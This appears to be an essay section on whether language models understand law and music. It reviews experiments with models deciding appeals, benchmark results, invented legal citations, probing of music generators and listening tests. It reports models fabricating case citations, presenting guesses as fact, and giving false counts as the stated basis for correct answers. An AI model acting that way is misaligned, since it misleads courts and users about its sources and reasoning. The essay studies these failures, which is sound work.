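In 1958 the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller argued about a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Hart held that "vehicle" clearly covers some things, such as cars, and that judges must choose whether it covers doubtful ones, such as roller skates. Fuller replied that even the clear cases depend on the rule's purpose. He imagined that local people wanted to mount a working army truck on a pedestal as a war memorial. Although the truck is clearly a vehicle, it is not at all clear that the rule forbids it. An ambulance answering an emergency call raises a similar problem.

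Suppose the council made the rule to keep people in the park safe. The table compares a program that looks things up in a list, a program that applies a definition of "vehicle", and a person who understands the rule's purpose.

| | Ambulance on a call | Truck on a pedestal |
|---|---|---|
| Look-up | Banned if ambulances are on the list, otherwise no answer | No answer, because nobody thought to list it |
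| Rule-follower | Banned, because it is a machine built to carry people | Banned, because it is a machine built to carry goods |
| Someone who grasps the purpose | Allowed, because it is there to save a life | Allowed, because a truck that never moves endangers nobody |

A programmer could give the rule-follower an exception for emergencies, but it would then need another for memorials and another for the next unforeseen case. The person can work out the exceptions herself. She would also change her answer if the rule had a different purpose. If the council wanted to keep the park uncluttered, she would object to the memorial but still allow the ambulance.

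However, a judge may understand why the ambulance ought to get in and still think that only the council can change the rule's wording. A strict answer is therefore weak evidence that someone has missed the rule's purpose.

*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) mentions an experiment in which Engel and McAdams asked GPT whether things like bicycles and skateboards count as vehicles. Its answers matched people's reasonably well. This is evidence about how GPT uses the word, which matters even for applying a rule literally, but not about whether it grasps the rule's purpose. The rule against vehicles in the park is also so famous, like the Monty Hall problem, that a model could answer from memory. A more informative test would use an invented rule, such as a ban on boats on a reservoir, and vary the reason for it. A rowing boat does no harm if the rule is meant to keep fuel out of the water, but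 it may do harm if the rule is meant to protect nesting birds. A model that grasped the purpose would change its answer when the reason changed.

### Models in the judge's place

Legal scholars call judges *formalists* if they follow the law as written, and *realists* if they depart from it when morality or policy seems to require this. To see which an LLM resembles, Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o an appeal that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges and 91 law students. In the appeal, a military leader had supported an army that committed war crimes. The legal question was whether his support was a crime only if he had "specifically directed" it towards those war crimes.

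Each participant received a precedent that supported either upholding the conviction or overturning it. The defendant either regretted the violence or had ridiculed the tribunal, a difference the designers considered legally irrelevant. GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, as calculated from the differences that Posner and Saran report.

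| | Precedent supports conviction | Precedent supports reversal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 76% |
| Students | 92% | 60% |
| Judges | 65% | 86% |

GPT-4o and the students followed the precedent more than the judges, who went against it, though this may be chance in such a small group. The judges were also harder on the unrepentant defendant. But GPT-4o upheld about three-quarters of the convictions when the precedent pointed the other way. Posner and Saran suspect that it had learned that most appeals fail. When they asked it to take the role of a legal scholar and assess the trial court's decision, it disagreed with the conviction much more often in those cases. GPT-4o may therefore have relied partly on how appeals usually end, as well as on its reading of the precedent.

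Posner and Saran also gave GPT-4o a story by Fuller in which trapped cave explorers kill and eat one of their party, and five judges with different philosophies give conflicting opinions. GPT-4o made sensible predictions of how each judge would decide the war crimes appeal: two would uphold the conviction, two would overturn it and one would be unable to decide. But when they told GPT-4o to apply each philosophy itself, it upheld the conviction every time. When asked to decide as a realist, it used policy to justify the result that the precedent already supported. This resembles the behaviour of the models that could define a concept but not use it, although a realist could also have upheld this conviction.

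Posner and Saran's *Silicon Formalism* (2026) describes a second experiment, with a more ordinary case. A woman is badly injured in a car driven by her friend, and a court values her pain and other non-financial losses at $750,000. Kansas limits such damages to $250,000, while Nebraska has no limit. The accident happened in one of these states, and both people lived in the other. A court in Wyoming must apply the law of the state where the accident happened. A court in South Dakota must apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the designers intended to be the state where both people lived. The designers also varied whether the woman or her friend seemed more deserving of sympathy.

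GPT-5 decided each of the eight resulting versions 25 times. Posner and Saran compared its decisions with those of 61 federal judges and several other models.

| Who decided | Decisions that followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

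GPT-4.1 followed the law in every South Dakota case and in none of the Wyoming ones, so its 50% score does not appear to come from guesswork. It apparently chose the state where both people lived, regardless of the court's rule. A test with only South Dakota cases would have made it look as good as GPT-5.

GPT-5's perfect score is good evidence that it could pick out the facts that mattered under each rule and ignore the rest. It probably didn't remember the answers, because it couldn't identify the earlier study when Posner and Saran asked where the materials came from. However, its task was easier than much legal work, because memoranda from both sides set out the rules and arguments, so it had to choose between two arguments but didn't have to find them.

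The judges' 52% doesn't show that they understood the law less well. They applied the limit on damages in 31% of cases, while the designers thought the law required it in 46%. Posner and Saran suggest that many judges thought it unjust to deny a badly injured woman full compensation. They also doubt that South Dakota's standard has only one right answer, since it tells courts to consider where the injury happened as well as where the people lived. One judge chose Kansas because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment all took place there. That could be a better use of a flexible standard than giving the same answer every time. Other judges may have confused the two states, as they had only 50 minutes.

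Posner and Saran leave open whether following rules strictly makes the newest models better or worse judges. Their results can't show whether GPT-5 understands the purpose of the rules, because a strict rule-follower would give the same answers with or without that understanding.

### Noticing that a precedent has gone

A lawyer also has to know whether a precedent is still good law. In *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025) tested five models in three ways, using 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the later decision explicitly overruled the earlier one. They gave the models the full text of the later decision, typically about 17,600 words. The table shows the results for the two best models.

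| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Name every case this decision overruled | 71% | 73% |
| Did the later case overrule the earlier one? | 75% | 42% |
| Did the earlier case overrule the later one? | 100% | 100% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models rely on shallow logic rather than legal comprehension, because they did best on the question they could answer from the dates alone. But a good lawyer would also answer that question from the dates, so success at it doesn't show shallow reading. The other two tasks are better evidence of a weakness. GPT-5 wrongly answered 55 times that a case had not been overruled, even though its input contained the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave more cautious answers, responding "unknown" 131 times.

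GPT-5 named the overruled cases correctly for 82% of decisions since 1954, but for only 6 of 17 from before 1882. Old opinions use unfamiliar terms and citation styles, so a modern reader might struggle with them too. The scoring was also strict, counting an answer as wrong if a decision overruled two cases and the model named only one.

The problem persisted in late 2026. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes how Harvey, a legal AI company, tested AI-written briefs. Even the strongest models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside. They also conceded points their client could have defended and dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. The last two failures are more relevant to whether models understand what they write, because a model can look up whether a decision still stands, but it has to follow the dispute to see which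 concessions will hurt its client.

Harvey has also tested models on more than 1,200 longer tasks from law firms. *Harvey Unveils Initial Results of Legal AI Benchmark LAB* (Baruo, 2026) reports that the leading models of May 2026 fully completed fewer than 10% of them. This result may be better than it sounds, because a model had to meet every criterion for a task, and there were about 75,000 criteria in total, or roughly 62 per task. If a model met each criterion 96% of the time and its errors were independent, it would complete only about 8% of the tasks.

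### Answering the Supreme Court

In an oral argument, judges interrupt lawyers with questions to look for weaknesses in their case. In 2025, Adam Unikowsky, a lawyer who argues before the US Supreme Court, tested whether an AI could answer such questions. In *Automating oral argument*, he describes giving Claude Opus 4 the briefs and main precedents from *Williams v. Reed*, a case he had argued, and then asking it the justices' actual questions. Unikowsky judged its answers clear and responsive, and found some arguments in them that he hadn't thought of. He concluded that a "robot lawyer" would be an above-average Supreme Court advocate.

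Unikowsky admits that Claude missed the point of a few questions, as people also do. Lawfare's *An AI Playground for the Courts* (2026) adds that the audio version, which used a synthetic voice, needed substantial editing. A bigger limitation is that the justices had been responding to Unikowsky, not to Claude. He left out a couple of questions that made no sense after Claude's answers, and no justice could press Claude on a weak point in its own answers. The trial therefore tested Claude's ability to answer prepared questions much more than its ability to defend a position as the argument developed.

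Unikowsky also asked Claude for three ways in which the Twenty-First Amendment, which ended Prohibition, supported his side. The amendment had nothing to do with the case, so Claude was reluctant to answer at first. When he insisted, it produced three polished arguments, including one that the Constitution sets clear boundaries between state and federal power. Its reluctance suggests that it could tell what was relevant. But its answer shows that it can make a case for almost anything, so a fluent argument is weak evidence that a model has found a good one. The same is true of human advocates, whose job sometimes requires this skill.

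Lawyers also use AI to prepare for judges' questions. *Facts & Fictions* (Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues, 2026) quotes the Supreme Court advocate Neal Katyal, who trained a system on 25 years of the justices' questions and writings before a case about tariffs. Katyal says it predicted the outlines of the argument he faced. A successful prediction could come from understanding the weaknesses of his case or from knowing what each justice usually asks. To distinguish between these explanations, one could hide a new flaw in a brief and see whether the system asks about it.

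### Trials with law students

Randomised trials give a better idea of whether AI helps with ordinary legal work. The first, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz's *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), found that GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their work only slightly and unevenly.

Schwarcz and another group then tested two newer tools in *AI-Powered Lawyering*: o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, and Vincent AI, which searches legal sources and gives what it finds to a language model. Each of 127 students did two tasks without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent (Michigan Law, 2025). The tasks included drafting a contract and analysing a complaint. According to LawNext (2025), both tools substantially improved work quality on four of the six tasks and saved time on nearly all of them.

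Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that recent tools improved overall performance by nearly 60% in a 2026 trial with about 100 students. The students first used AI to pull together the law from legal materials, then applied and revised it. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that those who had used AI at the start did better later, even without it. Schwarcz thinks the AI had helped them understand the governing law.

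These trials test a student and a model together, so we can't tell from them how much of the understanding was the model's. A textbook also helps students learn law, though it understands nothing, but it can't apply the law to a complaint that its author never saw. The gains are some evidence that the models could do so well enough to be useful, with a person to catch their mistakes.

### Invented citations

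The best-known failure of legal AI is the citation of cases that don't exist. Legal citations have a regular form. For example, *Brown v. Board of Education*, 347 U.S. 483, begins on page 483 of volume 347 of the Supreme Court's reports. This citation appears so often in training data that a model will usually predict the right numbers. If no case supports a point, the model can still predict two plausible names, a volume and a page, because the form of a citation is much easier to learn than the contents of every law report.

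A misleading question can have the same effect. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) asked models when courts had overruled certain cases, including some that no court had overruled. The models of the time gave false answers to between 58% and 88% of the study's legal questions.

In 2023 a judge in New York fined two lawyers $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin has since built a database of court decisions about such material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it contained 2,334 cases by late November 2026. In October, the legal data company Vaquill (2026) counted 1,492 US entries, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The database also includes cases involving judges, and one involving an arbitrator whose award a Quebec court annulled because it relied on authorities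 that didn't exist.

The number of new cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools. We can't calculate an error rate from the database, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many invented cases went unnoticed. But if use of AI grew over the same period, as surveys of lawyers suggest, the rate has probably fallen faster than the count.

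Invented citations show that someone failed to check, but they may not show that a model doesn't understand law. A lawyer who knows a field well may also misremember a case's name and still understand the rule, but she would normally know she was unsure and look it up. A model that presents a guess as a fact either lacks this awareness of its limits or fails to act on it. It may also explain that courts need real citations to verify an argument, and then supply a false one.

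Letting a model search a database of real cases reduces the problem without changing the model's parameters, which suggests that much of the problem came from a lack of access to records. vLex, which makes Vincent AI, reports in *Ready for Primetime* (2025) that the tool invented less than o1-preview, and even less than the students, in the 2025 trial. But UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools of this kind still hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time.

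Misdescribing a real case is better evidence of misunderstanding than inventing one, provided that the model had the text to read. Courts now see more misdescribed cases. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that a US appeals court observed in February 2026 that the problem often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. These errors are harder to detect than invented cases, which anyone can discover with a search, because a lawyer has to read and understand the decision.

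### Answering for an argument

A lawyer who signs a brief is responsible for everything in it, whatever tool she used. She has to defend her argument when the other side challenges it, withdraw it if it proves false and accept the consequences. An LLM can't be fined or lose a licence. If understanding requires being answerable to others, as Fenoglio argues about conversation, an LLM doesn't understand a legal argument.

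*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) makes a related objection to using LLMs to interpret legal texts. It argues that any person or computer can produce words, but a legitimate act of legal interpretation takes "something more", which supporters of LLMs have not plausibly explained. This may be a good reason not to let an LLM decide cases, but legitimacy is different from comprehension. A retired judge, for example, may understand a contract better than the sitting judge but have no authority to rule on it.

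The five-year-old who understood John's mistake showed that comprehension doesn't require responsibility. The lawyers who filed invented cases showed that responsibility doesn't require comprehension either, since they were fully responsible for arguments whose sources they had never read.

The argument from responsibility is more convincing if it relies on the ability to respond to a challenge rather than on consequences. In an Oregon case that Vaquill describes, lawyers removed fake cases from a brief but left in the statements of law that the cases had supposedly supported. The judge held that this did not correct the brief. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, reports a similar case from Delaware, where a lawyer deleted the quotation marks around invented quotations but kept the false descriptions of the cases. Someone who follows an argument, and is honest about it,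 sees which other claims must be withdrawn when one of its supports is removed.

Researchers could tell a model that a court has overruled one of the precedents in its brief, then check whether it revises every conclusion that depended on that precedent and leaves the others unchanged. Passing this test would be evidence of understanding on an ability-based account, even if no one could fine the model for getting it wrong.

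Even a person who has to answer for a decision may not reveal what led to it. In the war crimes experiment, the judges were harder on the unrepentant defendant, but none mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. A model's written reasons may also leave out what produced its answer, so a well-argued opinion is only partial evidence of how a judge or a model decided the case.

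## Music: composing, hearing and feeling

A melody can't be true or false, as a claim in a legal argument can, so it is less clear what there is to understand in one. People who say that someone understands music may mean that she can compose or play it correctly, hear its structure, explain how it works, or feel what it expresses. These abilities don't always go together. A child can sing in tune without knowing what a key is, a listener can cry at a song without being able to name its chords, and a critic can explain how a sad passage works but still find it dull.

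### EMI's mazurka

In 1981 the composer David Cope began writing a program called Experiments in Musical Intelligence, or EMI. According to the Computer History Museum's *Algorithmic Music*, he was putting off a composition that had a deadline. He hoped a program imitating his style would provoke him into composing, because he would hear its music and think "I wouldn't do that!" EMI later imitated Bach, Chopin and others.

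The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, in *Sounds Like Bach*, reduces EMI's method to two steps, "chop up" and "reassemble". The program cuts a composer's pieces into fragments and puts them in a new order. Each voice must move from note to note much as it does in the originals, and each fragment must appear at a similar point in the new piece as it did in the original. Hofstadter compares this to a jigsaw puzzle, where neighbouring pieces must fit together and the picture must make sense.

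In his book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter dismissed as "grotesque" the idea that a cheap music box might soon produce pieces Chopin or Bach could have written. In 1995 he found an EMI mazurka in the style of Chopin and played it on his piano. It had a few glitches, but to him it sounded new, nostalgic and a little Polish, and it seemed to express something. When he later lectured about EMI, he played audiences short pieces by Bach and by the program, and usually about a third of the listeners misidentified them. At the Eastman School of Music, nearly all the composition and theory teachers took EMI's mazurka for the real Chopin.

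Hofstadter already believed that people are machines of a kind, but he was troubled that a far simpler machine, which had never loved or suffered, might produce the music he had always taken for a message from one soul to another. He feared that Chopin, or music, or the human mind was shallower than he had thought.

EMI is weak evidence for any of these conclusions. It used material Chopin had written, so the feeling Hofstadter heard may have been Chopin's, much as a photocopy of *Silent Spring* keeps Carson's meaning. Cope also wrote the rules and chose which mazurka to publish. But Hofstadter asks a harder question, which is whether music has any content apart from its form. If it has none, a program that masters the form may lack only the feeling.

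### One chord resolving to another

A common way to end a musical phrase illustrates the different kinds of understanding. In C major, the home chord, or tonic, has the notes C, E and G. The dominant seventh, written G7, has G, B, D and F. When G7 moves to the tonic, B usually rises to C and F falls to E, each by a semitone, the smallest step on a piano.

Suppose a model works with chord names and has just produced C, F and G7. With invented numbers, its prediction might look like this.

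| Next chord | Probability |
|---|---|
| C major | 0.80 |
| A minor | 0.12 |
| F♯ major | 0.001 |

These numbers already contain a good deal of musical knowledge. C major is the usual continuation, A minor is a familiar surprise and F♯ major is very unlikely. A model with these probabilities can end a phrase correctly, and it can sometimes choose A minor to delay the ending, as composers do.

Theorists call the move from G7 to C in C major V7–I, after the positions of the two chords in the key. The same label covers A7 moving to D in D major, and the equivalent progression in every other key. The label depends on context as well as on the notes. F and E♯ are the same note on a piano, so G–B–D–F sounds identical to G–B–D–E♯, which theorists call an augmented sixth chord. In B minor, that chord normally leads to F♯ major, because G falls to F♯ and E♯ rises to it. A model that had learned only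 which chord most often follows G7 would still predict C, while one that represented the key would give F♯ major a much higher probability.

G7 creates tension for a listener, who may want the B to rise even if she has never heard of a dominant seventh. A probability of 0.80 resembles her expectation but not her wanting. The tension she feels can also differ from what she expects. Someone who has heard a piece fifty times knows that A minor is coming, but may still feel the interruption when it arrives. One could answer that part of her mind still predicts from general habit, regardless of what she remembers of this piece. A model could contain both predictions too, but this would leave open whether it felt anything when they conflicted.

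### What music generators represent

Some systems generate sound directly instead of choosing between chord names. MusicGen uses 200 tokens per second, so a half-second chord takes 100 tokens, none of which stands for "C major". If such a system resolves its chords reliably, it may have learned to represent them internally.

Wei, Freeman and colleagues (2024) used probes to look for these representations in *Do Music Generation Models Encode Music Theory?* They made short synthetic recordings that each isolated one concept. For chords, they combined 12 starting notes, four types of chord, three arrangements of the notes and 92 instruments, making 13,248 recordings. Using many instruments made it harder for a probe to succeed by recognising a tone colour. They trained probes on the activations of MusicGen and of Jukebox, an OpenAI system from 2020. For comparison, they also trained probes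 on standard measurements of the sound, such as the strength of each pitch. The table shows how often the probes were right.

| Concept | Jukebox | MusicGen (small) | Standard measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single notes | 95.1% | 89.7% | 94.1% |
| Scales | 97.8% | 94.9% | 97.2% |
| Chords | 99.7% | 99.0% | 99.2% |
| Chord progressions | 97.1% | 94.2% | 86.8% |
| Time signatures | 100% | 91.1% | 83.3% |

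The scores for notes, scales and chords show little about what the systems learned, because a probe can get the same information directly from the sound. Chord progressions are better evidence. The test used 19 progressions, some with the same four chords in a different order, and guessing would succeed about 5% of the time. The probes of both systems clearly beat the standard measurements at identifying the progressions. A probe of MusicGen's codec, which only compresses the sound, identified 33% of them, so the language model that works on the compressed sound makes the order of the chords much easier for a probe to detect.

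Two things limit what we can conclude from the study. Probes were more accurate on average for the small version of MusicGen than for the large one, which suggests that probe accuracy is a poor guide to how well a system composes. Wei and colleagues also didn't alter the activations to see whether the output changed, as researchers did with Othello-GPT. One could make the system represent B minor instead of C major and check whether the dominant seventh chord then moved to F♯.

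An earlier system called BachBot, trained to imitate Bach's chorales, used written notes instead of sound. *Automatic Stylistic Composition of Bach Chorales with Deep LSTM* reports that some of BachBot's artificial neurons came to detect tonics, chords and cadences (the formulas that end phrases), although nobody had taught it these concepts. On a model-based account, this is some evidence that a music generator can understand harmony, but not that it can explain harmony.

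### Listening or guessing

Language models that accept audio can answer questions about music in words, so we can test whether they hear music and can explain it. But many of these questions are easy to answer without listening. In *Are you really listening?*, Zang, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) gave a multiple-choice music test to models that couldn't process sound. The best model got 56.4% right, while guessing among four options would give 25%.

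One multiple-choice question was which instrument starts a piece: a synthesizer, a "rueful tune", an acoustic guitar or vocals. Llama 3.1 ruled out the rueful tune because it isn't an instrument, reasoned that acoustic guitars often open folk, rock and pop songs, and correctly chose the guitar. Models that could process sound also still scored well above chance when the researchers replaced the music with noise.

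Zang and colleagues measured how much a question depends on hearing by giving it to a text-only model and adding up the probabilities of the wrong answers. Guessing evenly among four options gives 0.75. The average for the original test was about 0.43, so the model gave the right answer an average probability of about 0.57 without the audio. The researchers then wrote more tempting wrong answers, which raised the average to 0.86. On the revised test, text-only models did no better than chance, and neither did audio models given only noise.

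Sourada, Vendrame and Hajič (2026), in *Music I Care About*, note that tests of "music understanding" often don't require perceiving music. *Assessing Factual Music Comprehension in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) paired questions with unrelated recordings and found that a common way of scoring free-form answers, by their similarity to a reference answer, couldn't separate good systems from bad ones. A fluent description of a slow, melancholy piano piece will fit many recordings.

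*PianoBench* (Bradshaw, Bukey and colleagues, November 2026) separates hearing from reasoning. It uses 250 questions from piano lessons on YouTube, about passages of 2 to 20 seconds. Models received each passage as a recording, as a written list of notes with their timing and loudness, or not at all.

| Model | No music | List of notes | Recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57% | 93% | Not tested |
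| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64% | 89% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62% | 89% | 64% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 49% | 87% | 56% |
| Qwen 3.5 Omni Plus | 52% | 57% | 63% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 45% | 58% | 45% |

The first column shows that the questions themselves still revealed a lot about the answers, so the gain over that column matters more than the score. Astra gained 36 points when given the list of notes. Five of its 17 errors came from faulty transcriptions or a wrong answer key, and most of the others involved longer patterns, such as a waltz-like accompaniment. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 17 points from the recording, but Gemini 3.8 Flash gained only two, although it did very well with the notes. Most of these models can therefore work out a great deal about music from the notes, even though they get little from a recording.

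They could still understand the structure, since a trained musician can also follow a score in silence. But a list of notes leaves out much of what people listen for. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Core Music Perception Tasks* (2025) points out that notation removes small variations in timing and articulation, which help make music expressive.

Bradshaw and colleagues also trained a small model on the lessons. When the teachers' remarks were next to the notes they described, the model later scored 56% with lists of notes and no written reasoning, about 10 points more than with no music. When the same remarks and notes were in separate documents, the notes didn't improve its score. The model apparently learned to use the notes only when the training data showed which remarks described which passages.

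### Hearing compared with people's hearing

Few of these tests include people. *The MUSE Benchmark* (Carone, Roman and Ripollés, 2025) gave ten listening tasks to four models and 200 people. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the models, detected a note outside the key every time, compared with 74% for the whole group of people and 90% for its most musically trained members. It detected changes of key in 88% of trials, compared with 65% for the whole group and 92% for the trained members. But it distinguished major from minor chords only 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The whole group scored 67% on that task and the trained members 83%. The trained group had only six people, so its figures are rough. Newer models may do better.

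This pattern is odd by human standards, because students usually learn to recognise major and minor chords before learning to follow changes of key. It also shows that a model's success on one musical task is weak evidence that it will succeed on another.

The model's explanations were worse than its answers. One task was to decide which of two rhythms had more accents off the beat. When the researchers asked for its reasoning, the model chose correctly in 37 trials but counted the off-beat notes correctly in only four of them. Untrained listeners also give poor reasons for correct musical judgements, and Schopenhauer thought even great composers could not explain what their music expresses. Unlike them, the model presented false counts as the basis for its answer.

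### Whether people can tell the difference

In a 2025 survey of 9,000 people by Deezer and the polling company Ipsos, 97% could not tell AI music from human music. *Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025) reports a less extreme result from a controlled experiment. The researchers played people pairs of songs, one generated with Suno and one by an independent musician. Suno users had shared the generated songs online, and the human songs came from a collection made in 2019, before Suno existed. The researchers kept 1,232 answers from 308 participants who had passed an attention check and didn't know any of the songs.

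When people named one song as the AI's, they were right 53% of the time for random pairs, which is no better than chance, and 66% of the time for pairs that were very similar in style. For similar pairs with lyrics, the figure was 75%. These rates leave out the 43% of answers in which people thought both songs or neither came from AI, or couldn't decide. None of those answers was correct, so only about a third of all answers were correct.

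People who had played an instrument for more than ten years did better, as did people who already knew about AI music. Listeners often mentioned the voices and lyrics, and those who paid attention to vocal or technical details were more often right. This is evidence about Suno's sound more than its composing, since a song with an artificial-sounding voice may still have well-made harmony.

Passing for human is equally weak evidence that a system understands music. In a test with 2,336 participants, people were only about 1% better than chance at telling BachBot's music from Bach's. *Survey on the Evaluation of Generative Models in Music* (2025) warns that such tests confuse sounding human-made with being good. It adds that untrained listeners may not know what sets a Bach chorale apart from other classical music, and so may not notice what an imitation lacks.

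In October 2026, a music theorist and composer who posts as aug5thmusic offered people a test of sixteen one-minute pieces in baroque style, some of them original compositions and the rest by recent AI systems. Participants guessed the origin of each piece, stated their confidence, rated the music and said whether they recognised it. In *Art-ificial Intelligence?*, the blogger Koenfucius (2026) describes taking the test and labelling most of the pieces as AI, with little confidence, partly because many were unimpressive. A listener who does this will identify nearly every AI piece correctly but get most of the human ones wrong, so accuracy on AI pieces and accuracy on human pieces need to be counted separately. The ratings can also show whether people like a piece less when they believe a machine made it.

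### Whether the maker matters

Koenfucius then imagines learning that a machine had painted some admired moonlit landscapes. They would still be attractive, but no longer moving. Shenton's *AI, Hyperreality & the Value of Creativity*, published in *Philosophy Now*, starts from the same observation, that discovering a work's origin can change our judgement of it even though the work hasn't changed. The critic Roland Barthes held that readers create a text's meaning, so the author's intentions shouldn't matter. Shenton replies that many people still care where a work came from, and that AI has exposed this tension without proving Barthes wrong.

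Shenton also uses Karl Marx's point that even the worst architect, unlike a bee making an intricate honeycomb, imagines the building before laying a stone. Part of this contrast is testable in music. Some generators plan a song's structure before they produce its sound, and researchers could check whether others represent a final cadence before they reach it. But Shenton takes Marx to mean conscious imagination, and finding a plan wouldn't show that a system was conscious of it.

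The value of a piece is separate from its maker's understanding. A forged Vermeer loses most of its value when experts expose it, even though the forger may have understood Vermeer's technique extremely well. Likewise, people could reasonably value AI music less because it connects them with nobody, even if the system that made it understood harmony perfectly.

In *Chinese philosophy exposes the limits of AI creativity*, Zappulli argues that creativity means perceiving something in a new way, which only a living body that interacts with the world can do. He draws on the *Zhuangzi*, an ancient Daoist text, in which a man called Huizi receives a gourd that weighs more than a hundred pounds. It is too heavy for a water container and too big for a ladle, so he destroys it. Zhuangzi asks why he didn't float on the river in it. The philosopher Margaret Boden describes creativity as combining ideas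 one already has, which is what Zappulli thinks LLMs do, but he concludes that creativity is more than that.

Music offers an example of what Zappulli means. A composer who has always heard G–B–D–F as leading to C may suddenly hear it as leading to F♯, and so reach a distant key. But a model could also make this move for the first time in a given style, by giving the same notes a different role. Zappulli would have to say that the model may treat the chord differently but doesn't hear it differently. That may be true, but his argument then depends on the experience requirement. The story of the gourd supports the idea that creativity involves seeing new uses for things, but it leaves open whether only living things can do so.

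### Moving a listener without feeling anything

The Swedish philosopher and clarinettist Torbjörn Tännsjö (2026), in *Kan AI komponera bra musik?* ("Can AI compose good music?"), sets out an argument that he thinks many sceptics have in mind:

1. All good music expresses feelings, attitudes or beliefs.
2. Only someone who has these can create music that expresses them.
3. AI has none.
4. Therefore, AI can't produce good music.

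Tännsjö accepts that the conclusion follows but objects to the second premise. He distinguishes what a person means by an utterance from what the utterance itself means. A tourist in Italy who wants cold water might mistakenly ask for *acqua calda*, which means hot water. Similarly, a piece might express grief even if its composer felt none.

The comparison has a weakness, because the conventions that settle what *calda* means in Italian are stricter than those of music. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would add that the tourist at least intended to speak Italian. Still, listeners who grew up with Western harmony will hear tension in a G7 chord whatever the composer had in mind, and composers can write cheerful music when they are miserable. The premise is therefore too strong if it requires the composer to have the feeling while composing.

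Koenfucius defends a weaker version of it using the philosopher Denis Diderot's argument that great actors don't feel the emotions they portray. Koenfucius says even these actors must know those emotions from experience. He compares a person moved by an AI's work to someone who sees a face in an electrical socket, and says the effect disappears once they learn that nobody is there. This describes how some people react, but it doesn't show that portraying an emotion requires knowing it. Hofstadter knew before he played the mazurka that a program had written it, and it still moved him.

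We can infer very little about what a composer understood from the fact that a piece moves someone. Birdsong and rain can be moving too, and neither has a composer. Control over the effect would be better evidence. Researchers could ask a system to set the same melody twice, once as raw grief and once as grief that has faded, and have listeners match the versions to the descriptions. They could then ask it to make the second version less sentimental without changing the melody. On an ability-based account, a system that did this reliably, in unfamiliar styles as well as common ones, would understand how music affects people, whether or not it felt anything.

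It would still lack a composer's own response to the music. A composer at the piano can hold the G7 for an extra bar, feel that the wait has become tiresome and shorten it. A generator trained on listeners' preferences has a substitute, since it has learned which endings other people liked. Beethoven could not hear his late works either, but he could imagine how they would sound because he had spent decades listening.
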